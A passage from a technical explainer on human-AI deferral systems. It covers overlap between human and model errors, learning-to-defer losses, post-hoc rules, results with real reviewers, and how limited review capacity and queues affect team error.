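An operator who knows only that the reviewer is right 90% of the time can't tell which row applies.

The nearly flat line in Liu and colleagues' data may partly reflect careless work. The workers mislabelled almost a fifth of the pictures in a set showing everyday things, and people who hurry make slips on easy pictures as well as hard ones. These slips have little to do with the model's confidence, so they flatten the line. More careful reviewers would make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors might fall on the model's hard cases.

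Liu and colleagues also sorted the images by how long people took over them and how much people disagreed. Both people and models did worse on the images that were harder by these measures. The two results are consistent if models struggle with most of the images that people find hard and also with many that people find easy. A deferral system passes both kinds to reviewers, and review works here because of the ones people find easy.

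### When people's accuracy falls too

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer decline. A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that a model gives instead of a single one. The length of the lists is calibrated so that they contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. A longer list indicates that the model is less sure. For a clear picture of a mug the list may be just "mug", and for an unclear one it may be "mug, bowl, bucket".

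The study had three tasks: naming objects in photographs taken from awkward angles, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and deciding what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. In each task, 50 people worked without seeing the model's lists. They were less accurate on items for which the model's list was longer, and Cresswell and colleagues concluded that people and models agree on which examples are difficult. The researchers had not planned this analysis and ran no significance tests on it.

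Despite this decline, passing cases to a reviewer still helps wherever the model's accuracy falls faster than the reviewer's. The decline in the photograph task may also have been steeper because participants saw each picture for only 0.22 seconds. A reviewer who could look for longer might correctly identify some of the difficult objects.

### How often people and models are wrong together

Other studies count how often people and models fail on the same items, regardless of confidence. In Shi and colleagues' data, the raters' vote was right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong and on about 76% of those it got right. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, both figures would have been close to the raters' overall accuracy of 62.5%.

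A correlation can express the same overlap, with 0 meaning that the errors are unrelated and 1 meaning that both sides fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The difference was larger in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images of legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and each model's was 0.26 to 0.34, while the correlations between models were 0.66 to 0.84. People share some errors with models, but fewer than two models share with each other, so a human reviewer can be more useful than an equally accurate second model.

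These figures also show how good a deferral rule has to be. Let u be the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer would get right, and v the share of its right answers that the reviewer would get wrong. If the model is wrong on a share m of the deferred cases, then:

- value of review = u × m − v × (1 − m)

This is positive only when m is above a limit of v / (u + v). For Shi and colleagues' raters, u is 0.367 and v is about 0.24, so review lowers error only if the model is wrong on more than about 39% of the questions it passes to them. For Bondi and colleagues' participants, u is 0.505 and v is 0.337, so the limit is 40%. The model was wrong on 42.3% of the images that the system deferred, just above the limit.

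On a yes-or-no question, a model with accurate confidence scores is never wrong more than half the time, because it would otherwise switch to the other answer. If reviewers are wrong on 40% of the cases they receive, deferring a case reduces errors on average only when the model's confidence is between 50% and 60%. An operator who set the threshold at 80% would add errors on average by also deferring the cases between 60% and 80%.

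The calculation assumes that u and v are the same at every confidence level, which may not be true. Shi and colleagues' raters might do worse on questions where Sonnet is both wrong and unsure than on its confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues' result points that way, since people did worse than the model on its least confident questions even though it got 62% of them wrong. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to errors, so many of the model's mistakes never reach a reviewer. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

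### Mammograms

Direct measurements are scarcer in medicine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit how often clinicians and AI fail on the same patients, and notes that current reporting standards don't seem to require this. It cites 2024 work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that lesions hard for radiologists to diagnose on screening mammograms are also hard for AI.

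A Japanese study, *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, supports the same conclusion. The software matched radiologists once the researchers excluded cases in which radiologists judged the lesion difficult to see. Among the remaining cases, it found 84% of the cancers and correctly cleared 89% of the cases without cancer. Subtle lesions remained difficult to detect even when radiologists had the software's help. The limit for these lesions seems to be how little of the cancer shows in the image, so a second look at the same image may not help much.

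A small pilot study found almost no overlap between the cases that were hard for radiologists and those that were hard for an AI system. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used 30 cases, 10 of them cancers. The AI system did badly on seven cases and more than half the radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was on both lists, which is about what chance would produce. In one of the cancers, 97.1% of the radiologists gave the right answer, while the AI system's score was a middling 0.449. A system that deferred on middling scores would have passed this case to radiologists who were almost certain to get it right. But 30 cases are too few to rule out a substantial overlap, and one or two more shared cases would have changed the conclusion.

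### When people disagree with one another

Many datasets have several people's labels for each item but no independent correct answer, so researchers often ask whether a model is uncertain where people disagree, using disagreement as a rough substitute for error. If people split evenly between two answers and one answer is right, half of them are wrong. But one dissenter among 50 is weak evidence about whether the next reviewer will be right.

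The results range from no clear relation to a fairly strong one. On image benchmarks, *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) reports no clear correlation between human and model uncertainty. For language models, *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between human uncertainty and a combination of several model uncertainty measures, on data not used for fitting.

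*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight models on CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of facial expressions. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, all eight models agreed while at least one person dissented. Singh and Pakrashi regard these photographs as a critical failure, because a system would decide them without detecting the ambiguity that people see.

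These images add little to team error. Most of the models gave the right answer on all but 8 of the 5,044 photographs, so a system that kept them would make almost no mistakes on them. The images that a system would pass to reviewers matter more. People disagreed on 64% of all the CIFAR-10 photographs, but on 85% of those where the models disagreed. For facial expressions, the figures were 72% and 88%. A system that deferred whenever the models disagreed would therefore give reviewers images that people disagree on more often than average, even though the models agree on most of the CIFAR-10 photographs that divide people.

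In content moderation, whether people and models find the same cases hard depends on how the system produces its confidence score. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested an inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence had almost no correlation with disagreement among the raters (−0.04), and was often very high on sarcastic comments that divided them. Yadav also measured how uncertain the same model was when answering six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult. This uncertainty had a correlation of 0.60 with human disagreement. For models built specifically to detect toxic language, the extra questions were unnecessary because ordinary confidence already tracked the disagreement.

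Yadav found that the model's ordinary confidence predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes better than the measure that finds contested comments. A platform that wants a person to take responsibility for contested comments should still send those comments to reviewers. But it shouldn't expect many fewer errors, since the next reviewer is likely to take one side of the same disagreement.

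### Why the measurements differ

These studies' results differ partly because they compare different things. Liu and colleagues sorted cases by the model's confidence, and Shi and colleagues sorted them by whether the model was right. A working system can observe only the model's confidence. Sorting by correctness makes the overlap between what people and models find hard look larger, partly because it picks out items with faulty reference answers. On those items, people and models who give the same sensible answer are both marked wrong. The studies of disagreement don't measure reviewers' accuracy.

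The share of cases deferred also differs. Bondi and colleagues' system deferred about one image in a hundred, and the model was little better than chance on them. Liu and colleagues replaced answers over a much wider range of confidence, which probably included many pictures that a person would find easy.

But the largest difference is probably in the pictures. An animal on the horizon may cover only a few pixels, and neither training nor common sense will make it much clearer. The CIFAR-10 models were trained on labels that were wrong nearly a fifth of the time, so some of their errors came from bad labels, which don't affect a person looking at the same picture.

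This also means the value of review can change when an operator installs a better model. In Liu and colleagues' results, a worker's labels removed on average about 31% of the five weakest models' errors and about 27% of the five strongest models' errors. The difference is small and comes from a single dataset, but its direction is what one would expect if better training first removes the mistakes that people could have corrected. An operator who measured how well reviewers handled the old model's deferred cases would need to measure them again on the new model's.

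## Can a system learn to pass on the cases that people do better?

Confidence-based deferral ignores how well the reviewer does on each case. In the 10,000-case example above, it sent reviewers the lowest-confidence band first, although reviews in the middle band removed three times as many errors per case. To choose the middle band first, a system needs data on which cases reviewers get wrong. *Learning to defer* means training the deferral rule on both these data and data on the model's own errors.

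### Putting the reviewer into the loss

Madras and colleagues start from training cases that come with a correct answer and a reviewer's answer. Let s be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it keeps it, and let γ be a charge for each deferral, such as the cost of the reviewer's time. Training then looks for the model and the deferral rule that together give the lowest total of:

- loss on one case = (1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (reviewer's loss + γ)

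If each mistake has a loss of 1 and deferral adds no loss, the average loss is the team error. Madras and colleagues use a smoother loss, based on the probability that the system and the reviewer each give to the correct answer, but the sum has the same form.

Rejection by confidence is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input. If the reviewer is wrong 8% of the time on every kind of input and γ is 0.02, the penalty for deferring is always 0.10, and minimizing the loss reduces to Chow's rule with that penalty. If the reviewer is instead wrong on 2% of clear scans and 30% of blurred ones, the penalty is 0.04 for clear scans and 0.32 for blurred ones, so no single confidence threshold is right for both.

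Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two real datasets, one about whether criminal defendants reoffend and one about patients' health. They simulated each reviewer with a second model that had information the first one lacked. For the defendants, this information was whether the person later reoffended violently, which settles the answer for everyone who did. The simulated reviewer was wrong 24% of the time and the first model 29%.

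In another test, the researchers reversed 30% of the reviewer's answers on younger defendants, which made the reviewer less accurate overall than the model. Systems trained on the reviewer's errors deferred fewer of the younger defendants and more of the older ones. The best of these systems were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. The experiment shows that a system can learn a reviewer's weakness when it depends on a recorded attribute such as age, though the researchers created this weakness themselves.

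### "Defer" as one more answer

If all mistakes count equally and deferral is free, the ideal rule of comparing expected losses becomes a comparison of two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that team error is lowest when the system defers a case if:

- the reviewer's chance of being right on this input ≥ the chance that the most likely answer is right

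A system should therefore keep a case that the model has a 60% chance of getting right and the reviewer a 55% chance, even if the case looks doubtful. It should defer a case that the model has a 90% chance of getting right and the reviewer a 97% chance. Confidence-based deferral would defer the first case before the second.

The system has to learn these probabilities or something equivalent. Training a neural network directly on the number of team mistakes doesn't work well. Training adjusts the network in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. But a small step in any direction usually changes no decisions, so the number of mistakes stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

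Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as an extra answer:

1. A network that sorts pictures into ten classes normally computes ten scores. Here it computes an eleventh, for "defer".
2. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the eleven scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. On each training case, the loss is −log(share of the correct answer). If the reviewer got the case right, the loss also includes −log(share of "defer").
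4. In use, the system gives the answer with the largest share, or defers if "defer" has the largest.

The term −log(share) is large when the share is small. If the reviewer got the case wrong, training lowers the loss by raising the correct answer's share, which leaves less for all the other options, including "defer". If the reviewer got it right, raising the share of either the correct answer or "defer" lowers the loss, but raising one leaves less for the other.

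The outcome of this competition depends on how often the reviewer is right on similar cases. Call that frequency q. Over many cases with the same input, the average loss is lowest when each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share of "defer" is q divided by 1 + q. Take a group of X-rays that look alike, of which 60% show pneumonia and 40% don't (the numbers are invented):

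| Reviewer right on | Share of "pneumonia" | Share of "no pneumonia" | Share of "defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | Defer |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Answer "pneumonia" |

All the shares in a row have the same divisor, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when q is larger than the probability of the best answer, which is also when the ideal rule defers.

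A surrogate with this property is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions gives the same decisions as minimising team error. A method that uses an inconsistent surrogate can fail to minimise team error however much data it has. Mozannar and Sontag show that a multi-class version of Madras and colleagues' loss is not consistent. When they used it to train a system to classify pictures, the system never deferred, because the model's loss on the training pictures fell towards zero while the reviewer's did not change.

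The consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, and real systems have neither.

### Rules for a model that is already fixed

An organisation that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it, but it can use a *post-hoc* rule, which leaves the model unchanged. In Raghu and colleagues' version, developers train a second model on cases that a reviewer has already decided, to predict whether the reviewer will be right. The system passes a case to the reviewer if the reviewer's estimated chance of being right is higher than the first model's confidence. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this method also produces the ideal rule.

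Both estimates have to be accurate probabilities. If a model's confidence is 90% on cases it gets right 80% of the time, the system will wrongly keep them when the reviewer's estimated accuracy is 85%.

A simpler post-hoc rule uses only the model's score and picks the thresholds that give the lowest team loss on past cases. Madras and colleagues used this rule for some of their simulated reviewers, but it couldn't adapt to the reviewer who was unreliable on younger defendants, because it treats defendants with the same score alike, whatever their ages.

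Mozannar and Sontag compared the approaches on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist. In the main test, the radiologist was always right if the image showed a medical support device and right 70% of the time if not. Training with their own loss worked best, followed by the post-hoc comparison and then the model's confidence alone. When they gave the radiologist a 70% chance of being right on every image, the post-hoc comparison and confidence alone performed equally well, as the equivalence for a constant reviewer predicts.

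A rule designed only to reduce total error can also spread the errors unevenly across groups. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer who was right 90% of the time regardless of dialect. They compared how often harmless tweets in African-American English and other harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The difference was 23 percentage points for the model, 3 for the reviewer, and 45 for the team under the post-hoc rule.

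### Training the model where reviewers are weak

A post-hoc rule can't change what the model is good at. Suppose a small model reads 600 scans of adults and 400 of children, and gets 20% of each group wrong. The reviewer makes no errors on adults but guesses on children. The best post-hoc rule sends the adult scans to the reviewer and leaves the children's scans to the model, which gets 80 of them wrong. If the developers had trained the same small model on children alone, it might have got 5% wrong, or 20 scans. That model would score worse on an ordinary test because it would do badly on adults.

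*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) studies how much this kind of joint training can reduce error compared with training the model first and the deferral rule afterwards. The answer depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of cases that models in the family can label in every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

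For any family of models with VC dimension d, they prove that there is a dataset and a reviewer for which training in two stages leaves team error at least 1/(d + 1) higher than training the model and deferral rule together. That is 10 percentage points when d = 9 and 0.1 points when d = 999. They also prove that, for the best choice of families, the gap is at most the VC dimension of the deferral rules divided by that of the models.

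These are worst cases, so we can't use them to estimate the gain on an ordinary dataset. But they suggest that joint training matters most for small models. This makes sense because a sufficiently flexible model can learn to read both adults and children without giving up one group to do well on the other. In Charusaie and colleagues' experiment with pictures and a simulated reviewer, the advantage of joint training also shrank as they enlarged the model.

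*Who Should Predict?* points out that joint training may produce a model with a high error rate on the cases it defers, which team error doesn't show. If reviewers run out of time, a problem the next section covers, the model is then a poor substitute for them. To address this, the paper adds a term to the loss that rewards correct answers on every case, including deferred ones.

### Why the best combination is hard to find

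*Who Should Predict?* also proves that joint training is hard for a computer even in a simple setting. A linear model for a yes-or-no question divides the cases with a straight line, or with a flat surface if there are many measurements. If some line separates the two answers perfectly, a computer can find one quickly. A deferring system needs two lines, one to separate "yes" from "no" and another to separate "keep" from "defer".

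The paper proves that if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no algorithm can reliably find, in a reasonable time, a pair of lines with a team error noticeably below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists. Guessing on a yes-or-no question also gives an error of 50%.

The proof uses a reviewer who answers "no" to everything. The team then answers "yes" only if the system keeps the case and the model answers "yes", so the "yes" cases must lie on the correct side of both lines. Computer scientists had already shown that finding two lines that mark off a set of points in this way is hard. A fast general method for learning to defer would also solve that problem.

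The result rules out a fast method that always works, but a slower exact search is still possible. The paper gives each training case two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the system defers it and one for whether the model gets it wrong. It then writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Standard optimisation software searches for the two lines that give the fewest team errors on the training cases. An operator can add conditions, such as a maximum deferral rate or equal error rates for two groups of people. The search becomes too slow for large datasets.

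For these, the paper proposes another surrogate loss. If the reviewer is right, the new loss depends on the shares of the correct answer and of "defer" added together:

- loss = −2 × log(share of the correct answer + share of "defer")

The new loss leaves out the share of "defer" when the reviewer is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's loss still penalises a low share for the correct answer when the reviewer would have got the case right, so the model uses some of its limited capacity on cases it doesn't need to answer. The new loss has no such penalty. In theory, minimising it finds a perfect combination if one exists within the chosen family of models. The paper does not establish whether the loss is also consistent.

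In one test on 1,000 artificial cases with a simulated reviewer, the lowest possible team error was 7.5%. Team error was 11.2% with the exact search, 17.8% with the new loss and 21.4% with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The exact search missed 7.5% because it minimised errors on the training cases and was tested on new ones.

### What happens with real people's answers

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated reviewers, and the choice of simulation can decide the result. Mozannar and Sontag, Charusaie and colleagues, and *Who Should Predict?* all use a reviewer who is perfect on some of the ten CIFAR-10 picture classes and guesses on the others. With five perfect classes, the reviewer is right on 100% of the pictures in those classes and 10% in the other five. A rule therefore only has to recognise a picture's class to predict whether the reviewer will be perfect or guessing.

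The researchers build a strong difference between model and reviewer into the test, and the method then finds it. In one such test with only 2,000 training pictures, Mozannar and Sontag's loss reached an accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the post-hoc comparison. This is good evidence that the loss learns a clear pattern from little data, but it doesn't show whether real reviewers have such patterns.

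Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test with real people's answers. About 50 crowd workers had already labeled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the researchers drew one label per picture at random to serve as the reviewer's answer. Reviewers were right 95.2% of the time on average, ranging from about 91% on cats to 97.8% on horses. Because this gap is only about 7 points, compared with 90 in the simulation, a deferral rule has much less to gain from matching cases to the reviewers' strengths.

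| | Deferral rate | Selective error | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 48% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Post-hoc comparison | 21% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Reviewers alone | 100% | – | 4.8% |

The learned rule lowered team error by 1.2 points compared with the post-hoc one, but it used more than twice as many reviews. Its team error was more than four times its selective error. The table implies that reviewers were wrong on about 6.8% of the pictures it deferred, compared with 4.8% of all pictures. The system therefore passed reviewers pictures that were harder than average for people, even though it was trained on reviewers' mistakes.

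The advantage over the post-hoc rule disappeared when *Who Should Predict?* tested the methods on the same crowd labels with a stronger, pretrained network. The post-hoc rule had a team error of 3.2%, compared with 4.0% for Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

That paper has the broadest comparison, with nine tasks that use stored answers from real people. The next table gives the team error for three of its methods, with the simulated picture test in the first row:

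| Task | Model's confidence alone | Post-hoc comparison | New joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, simulated reviewer | 25.3% | 37.9% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, crowd labels | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Hate speech | 7.4% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Predicting reoffending | 32.2% | 32.3% | 33.0% |
| Everyday objects, least image noise | 9.0% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| Everyday objects, more noise | 12.5% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
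| Everyday objects, still more noise | 19.1% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Everyday objects, most noise | 24.4% | 25.7% | 24.5% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-rays, clouded lung | 10.1% | 9.5% | 8.7% |

With the simulated reviewer, the new loss beat confidence alone by 4.8 points. On the nine tasks with real answers, its results ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.0 point worse, and the average difference was less than 0.1 points. Confidence alone had the lowest team error of the seven methods on four of those tasks. The paper recommends trying the post-hoc comparison first, on the grounds that it often does better than confidence alone, but it did so on only three of the nine tasks with real answers.

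Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The tests on everyday objects used about 240 images at a time, so one percentage point is two or three images. On the hate-speech and X-ray tasks, the answer counted as correct was a consensus that included the reviewer's own annotation, which probably made the reviewers look more accurate than they were. The reviewers had also labelled all the cases beforehand, for other purposes, rather than as part of a deferral system.

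Still, the difference between the first row and the others is hard to dismiss. Either real reviewers' strengths on these tasks varied little beyond what the model's confidence indicated, or there were too few labels to learn how they varied. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Operators should therefore compare any learned rule with a plain confidence threshold, using their own reviewers' answers, before adopting the learned rule.

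### Learning from few reviewer labels

Getting labels is a serious obstacle to training a deferral rule, because each training case needs both a correct answer and a reviewer's answer. A hospital can't ask a radiologist to read 50,000 old scans for this purpose. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting answers from many reviewers, because people share many habits. A rule trained that way fits the average reviewer and may miss what a particular radiologist does unusually well.

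When few cases have reviewer labels, training the model and the deferral rule in two stages can work better than training them together, because the model can learn from every case with a correct answer and only the deferral rule needs the reviewer's answers. Charusaie and colleagues found this in their picture experiment with a simulated reviewer. In their crowd-label test, Mozannar and Sontag trained a predictor of reviewers' mistakes on 5,000 labelled pictures and used it to fill in the missing reviewer data for 50,000 others.

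Another way to save labels is to choose which cases the reviewer labels. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm keeps a collection of candidate predictors of the reviewer's mistakes. It asks the reviewer to label cases on which the candidates disagree, then discards the candidates that turn out to be wrong. In theory, lowering the target error from 4% to 1% takes roughly one and a half times as many labels with this method, but at least 16 times as many with randomly chosen cases. The calculation assumes that one of the candidates predicts the reviewer's mistakes perfectly, which is unlikely with real people. The researchers tested the algorithm only on artificial data.

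*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) presents a method that doesn't use a trained deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction sets, the lists of possible answers described in the last section. If the list for a case has one answer, the system accepts it. If the list has several, the system defers to the reviewer with the best record of telling those answers apart.

Suppose the list for a photograph of a skin mark is "mole, melanoma". One dermatologist is right in 85% of cases across all skin conditions, but in 80% of past cases involving only these two. Another is right in 75% of cases overall, but in 90% of those involving only these two, so the system picks the second dermatologist. It calculates each dermatologist's accuracy on these two conditions by taking the past cases where both the dermatologist's answer and the correct answer are on the list, and counting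 how often they match.

Bary and colleagues compared this with several trained systems that choose among reviewers. On CIFAR-10 pictures, with reviewers based on real crowd labels, their method used 1,500 labels per reviewer and the trained systems 50,000. With one of the three networks they tested, the results were:

| | Deferral rate | Team error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 8.3% |
| Best single reviewer | 100% | 1.1% |
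| Bary and colleagues' method | 49% | 0.8% |
| Best trained system | 100% | 0.4% |

The best trained system made about half as many errors, but it had learned only which reviewer to ask, and it sent every picture to a person. Bary and colleagues estimate that, without pretraining, the strongest kind of trained system would need at least 17,000 labels per reviewer to beat their method reliably.

They also tested their method on photographs of skin conditions, with nine simulated reviewers who were between 14% and 80% accurate. It had the lowest team error on two of the three networks. On the first network, its team error was 10.4%, compared with 10.9% for the best trained system, but it deferred 39% of cases and the trained system deferred only 15%.

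The method learns which reviewer to choose but learns little about when a case needs one. It defers a case when the model's list is long, whether or not any reviewer is likely to do better. Reviewers affect this decision only through one setting for list length, which the operator tunes on 700 labelled cases to minimize team error. With only one reviewer, the method would be a form of confidence-based deferral. It also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at all cases of the same class, so it can't learn, for example, that a dermatologist misses melanomas mainly in blurred photographs.

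### The limit set by a perfect choice

A deferral rule only chooses between the model's answer and the reviewer's, so even a perfect rule can't lower team error below the share of cases that both get wrong, which was 22% in Shi and colleagues' data.

Real rules fall short of a perfect choice partly because reviewers use information that isn't in the model's input. A doctor may have the patient's history when the model has only an X-ray. Mozannar and Sontag imitated this by hiding the left part of every X-ray from the model, in training and testing, while leaving the simulated radiologist's accuracy unchanged. Every method's best performance dropped considerably, including that of the method trained on the radiologist's errors.

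An invented example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 100 X-rays look the same to the model, which is right on 70 of them. The doctor has medical records that settle the diagnosis for 50 of the patients, and she gets all of those right. She gets 30 of the other 50 right, so she is right on 80. A system that has only the X-rays does best by deferring all 100 to her, which leaves 20 errors.

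If the model's errors are spread evenly, it would also get about 6 of those 20 patients wrong. A perfect choice of which patients to defer would leave those 6 errors, but training can't produce that choice because nothing in the X-rays distinguishes one patient from another. The hospital could still get closer to 6 by telling the system which patients have a decisive record. The system would then defer those 50 and keep the rest, leaving 15 errors with half as many reviews.

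## What happens when more cases are deferred than reviewers can handle?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer is free for every deferred case. Real teams have a *review capacity*, the number of cases they can decide in a given time at a given quality. If the system defers more than that, some cases have to wait, get the model's answer or get no answer.

### Spending a fixed number of reviews

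As the 10,000-case example showed, a team with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases where the value of review is highest, even if the model is more likely to be wrong on other cases.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that if reviewers must take a fixed share of cases, total error is lowest when they get the cases on which their accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. This is true even if reviewers are more accurate than the model on every case. For example, a hospital whose radiologists read every kind of scan better than its model should give them the scans where their advantage is largest, which may not be the scans the model is most likely to get wrong.

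The value of reviewing the last case that fits into the budget sets the cut-off for review. If reviewing that case lowers the chance of error by 12 percentage points, a case where review would lower it by only 8 should stay with the model, because reviewing it would displace a case worth at least 12. The cut-off can also be used to estimate the benefit of extra staff. Another 100 reviews would remove up to about 12 errors, and somewhat fewer if the value of review falls quickly below the cut-off.

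The proof treats the reviewers' share as a quota they must fill. If they beat the model on only 5% of cases and their share is 10%, the rule also gives them another 5% on which they do the same as the model or worse. An operator who wants fewer errors should treat capacity as a limit and leave some of it unused when reviewers would not improve on the model for the remaining cases.

Reviews also take different amounts of time. An hour spent on cases with a value of 10 points that take ten minutes each removes 0.6 errors, while an hour spent on cases with a value of 6 points that take two minutes each removes 1.8. Ranking cases by value per minute therefore makes sense, although it can leave a few minutes at the end that are too short for any remaining case.

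Park and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters, using 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were right, and the researchers had put a known mistake into each of the others, such as a changed number, a reversed direction ("rose" for "fell") or a claim stretched beyond its evidence. One queue ranked the answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by how easy that type of mistake is to correct and how serious it is.

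With 144 reviews, a fifth of the total, almost every place in both queues went to a wrong answer. But the risk queue contained only about 43 mistakes that counted as repairable under the benchmark's rules, and the review-value queue contained about 102. If reviewers repair exactly those mistakes and spoil no right answers, the error rate falls from 50% to 44% with the risk ranking and to 36% with the value ranking. The difference appeared at every budget:

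| Share of answers reviewed | Mistakes left, ranked by risk | Mistakes left, ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% |

The experiment had no human reviewers, and its design favours the value ranking. The benchmark's rules count every changed number as repairable and every stretched claim as unrepairable, and the ranking uses ease scores that also depend on the type of mistake. When the researchers raised the figures behind those scores by 0.2, the value ranking did slightly worse than the risk ranking at the 20% budget, leaving 88.8% of mistakes in place.

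Weighted by seriousness, 67% of the wrong answers remained unreviewed under the value ranking, compared with 55% under the risk ranking, because many of the value ranking's reviews went to changed numbers, which had the lowest weight. A reviewer who can't correct a wrong conclusion can still withdraw the answer, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. An organisation that allows reviewers to withdraw answers might therefore prefer the risk ranking.

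### Waiting times rise before reviewers are full

A fixed budget suits a pile of cases that is complete before reviewing starts. More often, cases arrive throughout the day and form a queue. Suppose a team can decide 100 cases a day on average, and that both the arrivals and the time each review takes vary at random. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one case under review at a time, the mean time from deferral to decision is:

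- mean time in days = 1 / (reviews possible per day − cases deferred per day)

Multiplying this time by the number of cases deferred per day gives the average number waiting or under review:

| Cases deferred per day | Mean time to a decision | Mean number in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 100 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

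Cases wait even when the team has spare time overall, because reviewers can't use an idle half-hour in the morning to handle a rush in the afternoon. The closer the team is to full capacity, the fewer quiet periods it has to clear the backlog from busy ones.

When reviewers are near capacity, the waiting time is very sensitive to the deferral threshold. If a system handles 1,000 cases a day and its reviewers can handle 100, raising the deferral rate from 9.5% to 9.9% makes the average decision take five times as long, but a risk-coverage curve would show only a slight improvement in selective error. At 110 deferrals a day, the backlog grows by about 10 cases a day, so after 30 days it contains about 300 cases, or three days' work.

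An operator can also overestimate capacity by timing reviewers on ordinary cases. If reviewers decide 100 ordinary cases a day but deferred cases take 25% longer, they can decide only 80 deferred cases a day. If the operator then defers 80 cases a day, the backlog will grow without limit, instead of cases being decided in a mean time of 0.05 days after deferral. Reviewers could hurry, but they would probably make more mistakes.

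### Release, delay or refuse

Take the hospital in the earlier example, where the model keeps 70% of scans and misreads 4% of them. Doctors misread 15% of the deferred scans and the model would misread 20%. Team error is 7.3% if the doctors read every deferred scan. Now suppose they have time for only two-thirds of them, and the system releases the model's answer on the rest, chosen at random:

- team error = 0.7 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.8%

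The gain over the model alone has shrunk by a third, from 1.5 points to 1 point, because a third of the planned reviews didn't happen. The hospital would have lost less by releasing the scans with the lowest value of review. The risk-coverage curve still shows an error of 4% at 70% coverage, but the model is deciding 80% of scans and getting 6% of those wrong.

Releasing the model's answer is more dangerous if developers trained the model and the deferral rule together, since such a model may be poor at the cases it expects to defer. Suppose joint training cuts its error on kept scans to 3% but raises its error on deferred ones to 50%. Team error is then lower than before when doctors read everything, and much higher when they can't:

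| | Doctors read all deferred scans | Doctors read two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Jointly trained model | 6.6% | 10.1% |

The team's total error is 10.1%, higher than the 8.8% the ordinary model would have with no doctors. Staff availability changes with shifts and days off, so Alves and colleagues consider joint training unsuitable for real-world use. They instead train the model separately on all cases.

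The hospital could instead let the extra scans wait. Team error stays at 7.3% because a doctor eventually reads every deferred scan, but some patients get their results late. Team error doesn't include the harm from waiting, so an operator has to count it separately. Waiting only works if the shortage is temporary. If doctors can never read more than two-thirds of the deferred scans, the backlog keeps growing until the hospital releases or refuses some of them.

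In many settings, refusing a case has the same effect as giving a particular answer, even though the model makes no decision. If a bank rejects every account application that its software flags and no analyst has checked, it treats all those applicants as fraudsters. The costs that Alves and colleagues report for a simulated version of this task imply that rejecting every flagged application would turn away about 84 honest applicants per 100 at the lower of two alert rates, and about 92 at the higher one. A team error that leaves out refused cases would exclude these mistakes, just as selective error excludes the reviewer's.

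### Deferring less as the backlog grows

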